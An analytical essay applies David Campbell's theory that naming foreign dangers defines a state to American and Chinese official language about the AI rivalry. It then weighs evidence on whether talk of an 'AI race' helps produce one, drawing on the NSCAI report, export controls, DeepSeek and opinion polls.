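# David Campbell's Writing Security and the US-China AI rivalry

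## Campbell's argument that danger defines the state

David Campbell's *Writing Security*, first published in 1992 and reissued with an epilogue in 1998, is a study of American foreign policy and one of the best-known poststructuralist works in international relations. Poststructuralists study how language and practice give things their meaning, and they doubt that anyone can know facts apart from those meanings. Campbell argues that when officials name a foreign danger, they also define their own country, and that without this constant naming there would be no settled "United States" to protect. Most writers on foreign policy instead assume that the state exists first and then encounters dangers abroad.

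Campbell had the Soviet Union, Iraq and illegal drugs in mind, but his argument can also be applied to the US-China AI rivalry. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up, told Americans that they had to win a technological competition with China. A reader of Campbell will ask how such a warning defines the United States, as well as whether it is true. Some critics go further and argue that talk of an AI race helps bring the race about. Both ideas rely on premises that Campbell set out in 1992, some of which are much stronger than others.

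The timing of *Writing Security* explains much about the book. The Soviet Union collapsed at the end of 1991, and American governments lost the enemy around which they had organised four decades of policy. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and within six months the United States was at war over a country that few Americans had thought much about. Campbell used the invasion as his test case, asking how it became the greatest danger to the United States.

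### How an event becomes a danger

Campbell begins with insurance, drawing on the French theorist François Ewald. On this account, events such as fires and shipwrecks become risks only when someone pools them, works out their probabilities and treats them as a cost to a group. In Ewald's words, "Nothing is a risk in itself", and anything can become one. Campbell draws the general conclusion that danger is an effect of interpretation and that no event is inherently dangerous.

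Campbell then looks for cases where the interpretation of a danger doesn't match the number of people it kills. Many Americans regarded HIV as the country's main public health problem, he notes, although pneumonia and influenza, diabetes, suicide and chronic liver disease each killed far more people. The government declared a war on illegal drugs while legal ones did much more damage. He thinks the difference often depends on whether people can picture the thing as "alien, subversive, dirty, or sick", so a habit that already looks foreign to the community is more easily treated as a danger than a deadlier habit that is familiar.

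People commonly explained the invasion of Kuwait in one of two ways. Some saw plain aggression by one state against another, which a great power had to resist. Others saw the influence of oil, markets and the arms industry. Campbell admits that he is caricaturing both views, but he wants to show that both treat the danger, or the interest behind it, as a fact that a competent observer could identify. He calls this *epistemic realism*, the view that the world consists of objects independent of ideas about them, so that an analyst can trace events back to material causes. He instead studies *discourse*, the statements, images and practices that give a thing a meaning people can act on. A *discourse of danger* defines a community by marking something as a threat to it.

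### From difference to danger

Campbell links the naming of threats to what a community is by arguing that an identity exists only in relation to what it is not, which he writes as *identity/difference*. People create both sides at once when they draw a line between them. There is no list of American traits, fixed by nature or by God, from which one could work out who counts as foreign, and no ready-made list of foreigners either.

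The next premise comes from the philosopher Judith Butler, who argued in 1990 that gender is *performative*, meaning that repeated acts produce it rather than express something that already exists. For Butler, repeatedly behaving in a feminine way creates the impression of an inner femininity, which people usually suppose is the cause of the behaviour. Campbell proposes that the state works in a similar way, with "no ontological status apart from the various acts" that make it real. He adds that he is not comparing the state to a person with a settled character, since in Butler's account people do not have one either.

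Ordinary historical evidence supports part of this argument, and Campbell cites some of it. More often than not, the state came first and then set about making the nation that its officials normally claim was there before them. Benedict Anderson described the nation as a community that its members have to imagine. Charles Tilly found very few states whose borders match a prior shared language, religion or sense of self, and not even France or Germany qualifies.

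If a state has no identity beneath its representations of itself, it can never stop producing them. Stopping would expose that absence, and in Campbell's phrase "stasis would be death". He argues that if a government achieved the total security it promises, with every challenge gone and every identity fixed, it would have no reason left to discipline anybody, and the state would wither away. The state therefore survives because it fails to deliver that security. Campbell's main conclusion is that constantly naming dangers through foreign policy does not threaten a state's identity or existence but is "its condition of possibility", meaning that the state could not exist without it.

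The most important step in this argument, from difference to danger, has a gap. Even if identity requires difference, people can see themselves as different from others without fearing them, as Norwegians can with Swedes. Campbell fills the gap with an idea from the political theorist William Connolly. People who believe their own way of life is the natural one are troubled by others who live differently and do well, because those others show that other ways of life are possible. The others are then a threat because of what they are, whatever they do.

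Campbell gives a Cold War example of this. The McCarran–Walter Act, a 1952 immigration law, let American officials keep foreigners out on ideological grounds, and they used it against the Colombian novelist Gabriel García Márquez. Campbell finds it telling that a writer of fiction could count as a danger to national security while some real exercises of power between states "raise not a whit of concern". The example still supports his argument if, as an official could fairly have replied, the trouble was García Márquez's sympathy for Cuba and had little to do with his novels, because a novelist's sympathies are a danger only to people who already understand their country as the opposite of communism.

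Still, Campbell writes only that the mere existence of an alternative is "sometimes enough" to produce a sense of threat, which does not establish that every state needs threats in order to exist. A government can also keep reproducing a nation through schoolbooks, censuses, anthems, pensions and football teams. Campbell's examples support well the weaker thesis that a state whose leaders present its way of life as natural or universal will often turn difference into danger, and that the United States has a long record of doing so. For the stronger thesis that every state must keep finding dangers, he has the argument from performativity, which shows that states must constantly maintain themselves but not that they must use fear to do so.

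Japan is a useful check because it was an ally and a democracy. Nicola Nymalm (2020), in *From 'Japan Problem' to 'China Threat'*, recalls that in the late 1980s and early 1990s the American public rated Japan's economy a greater threat than the Soviet military. In 1989 the political scientist Chalmers Johnson argued that Japan had replaced the Soviet Union as America's most important foreign policy problem. Nymalm uses political discourse theory and rhetorical analysis, but Campbell himself wrote about the subject in a 1994 essay whose title pairs a "Japanese Other" with an "American Self". (*The Other* usually means whoever a community defines itself against.) The episode fits his remark that the objects of concern change over time while the techniques for making them dangerous persist. But it can also be explained without identity/difference. The United States ran a large trade deficit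 with Japan, and the alarm faded after Japan's growth stalled in the 1990s.

### Two meanings of foreign policy

Campbell's claim relies on a broader meaning of "foreign policy" than what diplomats and generals do, since most of what Americans think about themselves does not come from the State Department. He therefore uses the term in two senses, which David Mutimer (2009), in *My Critique is Bigger than Yours*, distinguishes by capitalization. *Foreign Policy* is the conduct of governments toward other governments. Lower-case *foreign policy* covers all the practices, at home and abroad, that "make foreign" by marking some person, habit or idea as not belonging.

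According to Mark Laffey's *Locating identity* (2000), foreign policy in the small sense supplies the images of otherness available in a given place, and Foreign Policy draws on them. A president who wants to present a rival as treacherous or diseased can use images already familiar from older stories about immigrants, radicals or addicts. Foreign Policy in turn reinforces the identity and helps to contain anyone who challenges it.

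Campbell says that identities are unstable and always at risk of failing to reproduce themselves, yet on Laffey's reading his history of the United States shows one identity persisting for a remarkably long time without a serious rival. This is partly because Campbell concentrates on people "acting in official capacities" and mostly leaves out popular resistance. Laffey also suggests that Campbell's account is missing the institutions that decades of speaking about danger leave behind, such as a Department of Defense and an arms industry, which make people more likely to go on speaking the same way. This criticism seems at least partly compatible with Campbell's argument, since he could accept that repeated performances create lasting institutions. But once those institutions exist, their budgets and payrolls help sustain the identity that he had explained through representation.

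### Interpretation instead of causes

Campbell follows what he calls a logic of interpretation. He accepts that nobody is likely to catalogue the "real causes" of events, and instead examines "the manifest political consequences of adopting one mode of representation over another". He asks how a certain way of seeing became available and what it allowed people to do. He does not claim that fear of the Soviet Union caused American identity, or the reverse.

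This makes his central thesis a *constitutive claim*, a claim about what makes something the thing it is, rather than a causal claim about what brought it about. In chess, for example, the rules make a certain position checkmate, but the loser's blunder on move thirty caused it. Likewise, one can hold that opposition to communism was part of what "America" meant in 1955 without holding that it produced any particular missile. The two kinds of claim need different evidence. To support the constitutive claim, a researcher shows that the descriptions of the enemy and the self depend on each other, so that removing one leaves the other without content. A causal claim requires a comparison to judge whether the missile would have appeared anyway, for other reasons.

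Campbell's refusal to make causal claims also separates his argument from the claim that officials invent enemies to hold on to power. That claim assumes officials who know who they are and what they want before they start inventing, whereas on Campbell's account, as Laffey puts it, "there is no doer behind the deed". Campbell differs on this point from constructivists such as Alexander Wendt, who also believe that ideas shape world politics. Mutimer reports that in the 1998 epilogue Campbell objects that Wendt keeps a ready-made state to do the constructing, and that even constructivists much closer to Campbell's own position keep an acting subject in some sense independent of the discourse.

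Constitutive claims are hard to keep separate from causal ones, and Campbell does not always do so. In other writing on the Gulf War, he treated the principle of sovereignty as what made American intervention possible, since it let the United States and its allies strengthen their own identities and put all the responsibility on Iraq. Laffey reads this as an explanation of why the allies fought and judges it as one, which seems right. "Made possible" is constitutive language, but a reader who concludes that America fought *because* its identity was at stake has accepted a causal claim that the interpretive method does not supply evidence for.

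Campbell's thesis also differs from securitization theory, with which it is often confused. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues in Copenhagen developed that theory in the 1990s. *Securitization* means presenting an issue as a security threat so that exceptional measures seem justified. In the standard case, a minister tells an audience that something it values is in mortal danger, and the analyst checks whether the audience accepts this and the normal rules are suspended. The minister, the audience and the valued thing all exist before the speech. For Campbell, the state itself emerges from such speech, and routine warnings matter as much as emergencies. Both approaches belong to a field that asks what security does politically, which Christopher Browning and Matt McDonald describe in *The future of critical security studies*. But showing that a government has securitized an issue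 does not show that the threat constitutes the nation.

### The charge that Campbell denies reality

Campbell writes that there is "nothing outside of discourse", but he rejects the frequent objection that this makes physical dangers unreal. Infectious diseases, accidents and political violence, he says, have consequences that are literally matters of life and death. He argues that people always encounter these dangers through some interpretation. He draws on the political theorists Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe, who give the example of an earthquake. It happens whatever anyone believes, but whether it counts as a natural phenomenon or as the wrath of God depends on the discourse people use to interpret it.

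This works as a reply to the crude charge. Campbell's argument also does not imply that any interpretation is as good as any other. He compares discourse to an economy in which some statements carry more value than others and power is unequally spread, and he insists that standards of judgment are shared and social, so no individual can make them up.

A subtler objection still stands. Knowing that every danger is interpreted does not help anyone tell a well-founded fear from an inflated one, which governments have to do every day. The discursive economy explains why some interpretations prevail, but not whether they are justified. Campbell can call the alarm over illegal drugs disproportionate only because he has figures for deaths from legal ones, which he sensibly treats as a measure the alarm should have tracked. The insurance analogy also supports the objection, because insurers construct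 risks but go bankrupt if they construct them badly.

Perhaps Campbell would say that ranking threats was never his task. That position is consistent, but it means a reading like his can show how a danger came to define a country without settling whether the danger existed.

### Whether an identity needs an Other

The other disputed premise is that a community needs outsiders to define itself against. The political philosopher Arash Abizadeh (2005) rejects it in *Does Collective Identity Presuppose an Other*. He names Mouffe and Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who based politics on the distinction between friend and enemy, as his opponents, but his argument also applies to Campbell. Abizadeh starts from two plausible ideas about individuals. Hegel held that a person needs recognition from another self to be a self, and Charles Taylor that people develop their sense of who they are in dialogue.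 Abizadeh argues that applying these ideas to nations commits a fallacy of composition, because it assumes that what is true of each part must be true of the whole. A person has to get recognition and dialogue from others, but a nation's members can provide both to one another. On his account, even a global identity with no outsiders is logically possible, though it might be hard to achieve.

Abizadeh also accuses Mouffe of confusing difference with otherness. He accepts that identity presupposes difference, but argues that this does not mean identity requires an external Other, let alone hostility toward one.

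Felix Berenskoetter (2012), in *Parameters of a national biography*, offers an alternative to the premise. He argues that a nation-state is held together by a biographical narrative, a story that gives meaning to its members' shared place in space and time. They look back on a past they have lived through and forward to a future they imagine. Such a story can have villains, but they need not be foreign. Since 1945, for example, many Germans have defined their country largely against what it did under the Nazis, so the Other in their story is an earlier Germany.

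The best defence of Campbell's side comes from Viacheslav Morozov (2019), in *Community Beyond Hegemony*, who builds mainly on Laclau and Mouffe and cites Campbell only in support. Morozov thinks Abizadeh begs the question by starting with individuals. If the world is already divided into persons, a border is just a way of sorting them, and people can be sorted without hating anybody. Poststructuralists reject this starting point. They see the social world as a field of equal differences with no natural groupings, so something has to turn one difference into a boundary while the others remain mere differences. A neutral line cannot do this because, as Laclau argued, it is continuous with what lies on either side. Only a limit beyond which "we" could no longer be "we" closes a community off, and such a limit is antagonistic by definition. Morozov rejects the suggestion that the outside might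 stay vague, arguing that it eventually appears as a particular Other, perhaps a temporary one.

This is a serious answer, and it shows that the dispute doesn't rest entirely on a simple confusion of parts and wholes. But it will convince only readers who already accept the level field, not those who think a shared language, a river or three centuries of common taxation can hold people together without an enemy. Morozov also says that the boundary can run anywhere in political space and need not coincide with a state's borders, so the Other might be a domestic party, a class or the nation's own past. Campbell can accept this, since his lower-case foreign policy already covers enemies within, but the strong thesis then implies nothing about foreign rivals in particular. Even if every political identity needs an antagonist, no state needs that antagonist to be China, the Soviet Union or Japan.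 The claim that a given rival plays this part for a given country at a given time is historical, and the evidence for it has to come from what people in that country said and did.

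## How American and Chinese talk about AI defines each country

Whether China serves as America's Other in AI policy depends on what officials have said and written. One obvious source is the NSCAI's 2021 final report, which opens with a short letter from the commission's chair, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and its vice chair, Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. Campbell's cases are all older, but his questions also apply to this letter. What danger do Schmidt and Work name, whom do they present as endangered, and what kind of country does "America" become?

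### Three sentences from the commission

Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, warn early on that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They locate the danger at home, in a government that has been slow to adopt AI. They portray the whole country as endangered because it should be ready for a fight but has let its readiness decline. They name no foreign opponent in this sentence, although "defend" and "compete" imply one.

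The opponent appears a few paragraphs later: "China's plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans." Any large country has plans and resources, and most hope for progress, so the sentence identifies a foreign danger without pointing to any act. This fits Connolly's idea that people can feel threatened by others who live differently and do well. Many Americans were evidently not concerned in 2021, and by writing "should", Schmidt and Work present concern as something that Americans owe their country. In their defence, they then give reasons for concern. They judge China to be a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications, and they take seriously its ambition to overtake the United States within a decade.

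The third sentence fits Campbell's argument best: "The AI competition is also a values competition." The letter calls China's domestic use of AI "a chilling precedent for anyone around the world who cherishes individual liberty" and a counterpoint to "how we believe AI should be used". It now presents lovers of liberty everywhere as the people in danger and America as their spokesman, and it defines America's character almost entirely by contrast with China.

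One way to test the constitutive claim is to imagine Schmidt and Work's text without any mention of China. The paragraph on values would lose most of its point, but much of the description of America would remain. They also describe a country that built the interstate highways under Eisenhower, set up a National Security Council after the Second World War and attracts skilled immigrants. This description is closer to Berenskoetter's national biography than to identity/difference.

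Some of the dangers they describe have little to do with identity. They warn that a single plant makes the vast majority of the most advanced chips, and that only 110 miles of water separate it from China. A reader with no view on liberty could worry about that. The letter is good evidence that two senior figures used China to explain what America stands for, but it doesn't show that they would have had nothing to say about America without China.

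In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*. In that title, the danger is that someone else might finish first, and America is only a competitor that means to win. The title names no values, so any government with enough computing power could use it.

### From late developer to rival system

American officials did not always describe China as a danger. The George W. Bush administration's 2002 National Security Strategy welcomed "a strong, peaceful, and prosperous China" and predicted that the Chinese would in time find political freedom to be the only source of national greatness. It plainly treated the American way of life as the natural one, and China as different because it had not yet caught up. Barack Obama was still fairly relaxed in 2010, when he compared worries about China to the worries about Japan in the 1980s, which he said had made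 American companies leaner and more innovative.

The tone changed in 2017, when Donald Trump's first administration announced in its National Security Strategy that "great power competition returned" and that engaging with rivals had failed to change them. Joe Biden's administration presented this competition as a contest between democracies and autocracies, which it described in its 2022 strategy as a test of "which system of governance can best deliver".

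*Narrating and Practising the US–China "Tech War"* (Bode, Ducci and Lee, 2025) traces this change through official American statements on technology and China from January 2009 to March 2024. Officials had relied on a story of "capitalist peace", in which trade makes conflict less likely. From Obama's second term, they gradually adopted a story of great-power competition, in which the same trade is a weakness and China went from potential partner to "Other". Policy also changed, with the Commerce Department putting the telecoms company Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019 and export controls on chip technology following in 2022. For a while, the two governments renewed even their 1979 scientific cooperation agreement for only six months at a time, before extending it for five years in December 2024.

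Bode and colleagues find that many officials, analysts and academics repeated and adjusted the new story until it seemed like common sense, without following a grand plan. Their account, which draws on theories of discourse and practice, is close to Campbell's in that no mastermind invents an enemy. Bode and colleagues go further than Campbell by offering the narratives as an alternative to the view that China's growing power made the change inevitable.

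The 2002 strategy is hard to explain with a simple reading of Campbell, because it contains a strong sense of difference but hardly any fear. Connolly's idea explains it better. China confirmed the American way of life while it was poor and expected to become democratic, but called it into question by growing rich without becoming democratic. The same growth also paid for ships, missiles and research laboratories, so disappointment and military worry arrived together. The official texts contain plenty of both, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

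Technology took on a special role in the Biden version. Officials spoke of *digital authoritarianism*, a loose term for censorship, surveillance, disinformation and other digital repression. In this story, free societies created the internet, autocrats learned to use it against freedom, and China was now exporting the method. The administration sponsored prizes for "democracy-affirming" technology and tried to win allies over to the idea.

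Democratic technology was hard to distinguish from authoritarian technology. In 2023 the White House conceded that people within democratic governments had used commercial spyware on their own citizens without proper legal authority. The political scientist Steven Feldstein, in a 2021 book on digital repression, found that governments buy Chinese surveillance tools for many reasons and mostly use them to replace or speed up repression they already practise. Companies in democracies sell such tools too. Campbell made a similar point about the distinction between legal and illegal drugs. The parallel between democracies and China is limited, however, because the Chinese state's repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang is well documented and much worse than a spyware scandal.

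The story of democracies against autocracies may have caught on when it did because Americans were badly divided and China gave them something to agree about. China would then be what theorists call a significant Other, a counterpart against which people who share little else can recognise themselves. The 2022 strategy offers some support for this. It acknowledges that political passions sometimes tear "at the fabric of the nation" and notes in the same passage that competing with autocracies had support from both parties. This is evidence of what officials hoped for, but it doesn't show that Americans felt any more united, or that officials chose the story because of the division.

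In his 2023 State of the Union address, Biden was talking about political violence and voting rights at home when he said, "Democracy must not be a partisan issue. It's an American issue." The Other in that line is more plausibly an American extremist than the Chinese Communist Party, so the line adds less support than it seems to. Morozov's argument about movable boundaries allows for this.

Talk of rival systems did not rule out cooperation either. Jake Sullivan, who had been Biden's national security adviser, recalled in China-US Focus that Biden and Xi Jinping made their first substantive joint statement on the security risks of AI in November 2024. A year later, the second Trump administration issued a National Security Strategy that promoted America First policies and dominance in the Western Hemisphere. China Focus's *The Sun Never Sets on U.S.-China Rivalry w/ Sun Chenghao* describes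 this as a break from traditional foreign policy. Officials had largely stopped presenting America as the leader of the world's democracies, yet they were still racing China. Perhaps a country can change how it defines itself while keeping the same Other, or perhaps the rivalry never depended much on any particular account of what America is.

### National rejuvenation and the American bully

Chinese officials tell a story in which the roles are reversed. In this story, which they have called the Chinese Dream since 2012, Japan and the Western powers humiliated a great civilisation, and the Chinese people are now restoring it to its proper place through modernisation and hard work. Technology is part of this restoration, and in 2020 Xi described innovation in core technologies as the foundation for making China a science and technology superpower.

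Chinese state media present the United States as the country that wants to stop China's development. Xinhua, the state news agency, wrote of American "digital hegemony" in 2020, and in 2021 it attributed "strategic anxiety" to a declining power that had become "increasingly overbearing". In 2023 a Xinhua writer complained that the Americans had attached "democracy" and "human rights" labels to high technology to excuse a "technological blockade". The questions asked of the commission's letter also apply here. In Xinhua's account, the danger is the blockade, which threatens China and every other country that wants to develop, and China is a peaceful moderniser held back by a bully.

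Each government also describes its own actions as a response to the other's. Obama's officials presented their "pivot" to Asia as a response to Chinese assertiveness, while Chinese officials presented it as the cause of the tension. Chinese officials also reject the American portrayal of China as autocratic. They call for the "democratization of the international order" and portray the United States as undemocratic for imposing its will on other states. Xi told Biden in Bali in 2022 that democracy versus authoritarianism was not the defining feature of the world, and warned a year later that such talk could lead to a clash of civilisations.

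Both states define themselves through the other, but China does so less. The oldest villains in China's national story are the foreign powers of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The United States has since taken over their role, and the story could probably continue without it. China has also sought technological self-sufficiency since Mao, long before Washington worried about Chinese AI. Xinhua's English reports are written for foreigners, so they are good evidence of how the Chinese government wants to look abroad but weaker evidence of how Chinese people understand their country.

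American and Chinese official language has recently become more similar. Mitter (2025) compares Xi's 2023 call for "greater self-reliance" with Trump's January 2025 promise that "America will once again be self-sufficient". Neither man was talking specifically about AI, but both presented dependence on foreigners as the danger. Leaders can explain that danger to voters or party members without a theory of democracy or autocracy.

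Each side has also come to treat the other's storytelling as part of the threat. The Communist Party's congress in 2022 promised to "better tell China's stories". The NSCAI had already asked for measures to "counterbalance the narrative of China's technological dominance", even though its chairs had just told Americans how far China had come.

### Chinese Americans and the "Yellow Techno-Peril"

In 2019 Kiron Skinner, then head of policy planning at the State Department, reportedly called China the first great-power competitor that is "not Caucasian". Chinese state media have quoted the remark ever since. In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, Kerry McInerney (2024) argues that talk of an AI arms race also reuses much older racial images.

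McInerney followed coverage of the race through 2022 and 2023 for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. Much of it presents the race as a contest between civilisations. Craig Smith, a journalist who also worked with the NSCAI, traced China's advantage in data partly to Confucius and to the "docility" of Chinese citizens. Lieutenant General Richard Moore of the US Air Force said in 2023 that Americans had a moral compass for military AI because theirs is "a Judeo-Christian society". A rivalry described in this way has no obvious end, because a government can change its policy on surveillance but can do little to change its country's cultural heritage.

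The "Yellow Peril" of the title is the old Western fear that Asian people would overrun the West. McInerney combines it with *techno-Orientalism*, a term David Morley and Kevin Robins coined in 1995 for Western unease about a technologically advanced Japan. The fear of Japan had victims in the United States. In Detroit in 1982, two men from the car industry beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draftsman, to death while blaming him for lost jobs.

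Saying that China's progress should concern "all Americans" puts Americans of Chinese descent in an awkward position, because other Americans may be concerned about them too. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. *MIT Technology Review* found that 88% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Campbell would call this lower-case foreign policy, in which a danger abroad helps to mark some people at home as foreign. McInerney makes the same point without citing Campbell, drawing on Asian American studies and Edward Said's work on Orientalism.

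## Whether talk of a race helps to produce one

Critics of *race framing*, which describes AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one of them must win, often say that it makes the contest worse or even creates it. They describe a cycle in which American officials' talk of a race makes it easier to approve military spending, export controls and lighter regulation. Chinese leaders see these measures as hostile and respond, and American officials then cite the response as proof that the race was real.

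The claim that talk of a race helps to produce one is causal, so it goes beyond Campbell's constitutive claim. A critic who makes it has to show, at each step, that events would have gone differently if officials had talked differently.

The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, applied it only to prophecies that are false at first. In his example, a sound bank fails because depositors hear that it is failing and withdraw their money. If the bank had already been insolvent, the rumour would have been correct. Whether American talk of a race is a self-fulfilling prophecy therefore depends partly on whether China was racing before Americans said it was, and on what it was racing for.

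### From a caution to a "dangerous fiction"

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) made an early, cautious version of the argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They considered the risks of the race story as well as the risks of an actual race, such as companies cutting corners on safety. They also accepted that the story reflected real changes, because research groups were competing for a limited pool of talent and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

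The anthropologist Lucy Suchman was less cautious when Hendrix interviewed her for *AI and National Security* (2021), a month after the NSCAI's final report. She said people talk about arms races as if they occurred naturally, but the races "are generated through those discourses" and the investments that follow. Calling something a race makes investment a necessity instead of a choice, which benefits those seeking the money. Suchman noted that the commission's members included current and former managers of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. She saw a similar loop in the commission's argument that the armed forces needed more AI because AI would speed up war beyond what people can follow.

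Ó hÉigeartaigh has since concentrated on the race to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and to the superintelligence that might follow. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a 2026 paper he wrote with three colleagues, attributes the story of this race mostly to American companies, investors and policy organisations. In 2017, for example, OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later decided this was a sales pitch. Transformer quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh calling the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", and adds that the story could be self-fulfilling.

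CSET's *Mainframes*, a study of AI rhetoric by a Georgetown University think tank, found that the Americans who most often used the race frame to motivate others came from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department. Outside the United States, the people who used it this way were most often from the French and Russian governments.

People with something to sell can still be right about a threat, and Transformer acknowledges that some advocates of the race story sincerely believe it and have legitimate concerns. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* covers a later collection of essays from Cambridge, whose contributors think the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. But Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that is false at the start, so the framing can't be self-fulfilling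 if it was already accurate.

### DeepSeek and the H800 chip

Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, describe the whole loop in a single case. In January 2025 the Chinese startup DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with American ones while using a small fraction of the computing power people assumed such models needed. Within days the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, was repeating the phrase "Sputnik moment". China's state news agency, Xinhua, celebrated an "arrival out of nowhere". Liu and Widder compared what the US government, Chinese state media, and users of the American forum Reddit and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu said about DeepSeek over the following months.

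DeepSeek had trained its model on Nvidia's H800, a reduced-specification chip that Nvidia could sell in China under American export controls. American officials saw the chip as evidence of gaps in the controls. A House committee accused Nvidia of designing chips to get around them, and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhua's website presented the same chip as evidence that the blockade had failed. It accused the United States of trying to strangle Chinese industry and said DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that chip controls could hold back Chinese AI.

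The two online publics saw the chip in other ways. Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but noted that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. Reddit users talked mostly about Nvidia's share price, which had fallen sharply on January 27, reducing the company's value by nearly $600 billion in a day. Since all four groups were discussing the same hardware, the comparison is good evidence that the chip itself did not determine what it meant to them. Campbell says much the same about dangers, but Liu and Widder draw on the historian Paul Edwards, who showed that Cold War computers were both machines and metaphors.

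Liu and Widder argue that talk of a race helps to produce one. People use it to authorise spending, restrictions and new institutions, which others then cite as proof of the race. They call this process "discursive-material articulation". For example, export controls led Nvidia to make a weaker chip, a Chinese laboratory did well with it, and American officials treated that success as a reason for more controls. Likewise, people fund data centres because they believe that AI improves with ever more computing power, and the data centres then seem to confirm that belief. When R1 cast doubt on the belief, American officials argued for building even faster.

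The account of the chip is more convincing than the account of the data centres. Nvidia would not have made the H800 without export controls, so officials were citing a product of their own earlier policy. The data centres have a simpler explanation, which is that models trained with more computing power had been getting better. Even for the chip, Liu and Widder have no comparison case. A government that had never spoken of a race might also have tightened a rule that a company had found a way around.

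### From words to policy

The study of the "tech war" by Bode and colleagues provides the most systematic evidence on how American officials' language and policy changed. They read 118 documents: 15 from Obama's two terms, 48 from Trump's first term and 55 from Biden's. Language and policy changed together, but the study can't show that the language came first. Bode and colleagues say they trace a constitutive process "instead of delving into causal mechanisms". They also define a practice as saying and doing together, so an export control is part of the process they trace as well as a possible result of it.

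Some of Bode and colleagues' evidence suggests that the rivalry came before the talk of a race. In December 2016 Obama blocked a Chinese-backed purchase of the American subsidiary of Aixtron, a German semiconductor firm. It was only the third time in more than 25 years that a president had prohibited a foreign investment, and it predated 103 of the 118 documents. Bode and colleagues also say that China's 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, and its 2017 plan for AI damaged relations. They add that American officials were already worried about Chinese economic pressure on neighbours such as Japan and South Korea. All of this is consistent with the view that China's conduct changed American policy.

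Export controls connect a text to a policy more closely. In 2021 the NSCAI asked for tighter controls on chip-making equipment, and in October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping ones. Transformer cites a *WIRED* report that attributed the key work to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and in the White House science office, including Jason Matheny, who had also worked at the commission. This shows how a warning can become policy, although if the same few people had feared Chinese AI all along, that fear could explain both.

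The evidence on spending is mixed. The Defense Department's budget request for AI more than doubled, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but the commission had called for a fivefold increase.

It is easier to show that companies argued regulation would help China than to show that the argument worked. A photograph of Mark Zuckerberg's notes at his 2018 Senate testimony showed the words "break up strengthens Chinese companies", according to the AI Now Institute. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

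*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses frequently appealed to national rivalry. One of them, Rijul Gupta of the company DeepMedia, warned senators against copying China's state-driven regulation. Others have opposed American rules on the grounds that China might not impose similar ones. Opponents of regulation can therefore cite China whether they think its rules are too strict or too lax.

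By 2025 hardly anyone in Washington disputed the framing of AI as a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes agreement across government, civil society and both parties that the country must not lose, so any regulation must not slow it down. At a Senate hearing that May, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both talked about beating China. An article in Lawfare criticizes the framing for treating marginal benefits as imperatives, and so displacing the cost-benefit analysis applied to other technologies.

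But people who agreed that there was a race still disagreed on policy. Biden's officials concluded that they had to keep advanced chips from China. David Sacks, who became Trump's AI adviser, said that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology, and that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. If describing the rivalry as a race can be used to justify both withholding chips and selling them, it seems to affect the arguments people in Washington must make more than the policies they choose.

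### Experiments and polls

The second step of the loop may also depend on whether hearing about a race changes what people support. The closest American test is in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2018 survey of 2,000 adults. The researchers told every participant in the experiment that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read one of three short articles. The first called for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The other two warned of catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other Stephen Hawking.

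Only the Musk article had a clear effect. It reduced support for more US investment in military AI by 27%. The call to stay ahead of China changed little, which is some evidence against the claim that talk of a race is self-fulfilling. However, the opening statement may already have persuaded people, and since everyone read it, the experiment can't show what they would have thought without it.

*US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* reports a randomised online experiment in which researchers reminded Chinese internet users either of the AI competition with the United States or of American sanctions on Chinese companies. The reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies. This suggests that talk of rivalry can make people readier to give companies what they want, although the researchers did not measure support for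 government spending or AI regulation.

Polls show that Americans can accept the race framing and still want regulation. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. Most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead in AI. In an earlier poll by the same firm, most voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down.

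None of these studies directly tests whether people who have heard about a race differ from people who haven't in their support for AI spending or regulation. Even a clear result from such a test would cover only part of the second step, because officials can impose export controls without asking the public.

### How China responded

There is reasonable evidence that American measures provoke Chinese ones. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls and Chinese escalation feed each other. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Biden's chip restrictions were at least as likely to spur Chinese innovation as to contain it. But in both accounts, the controls cause the Chinese response. Chinese companies would have been just as short of chips if Washington had imposed the same controls without mentioning a race.

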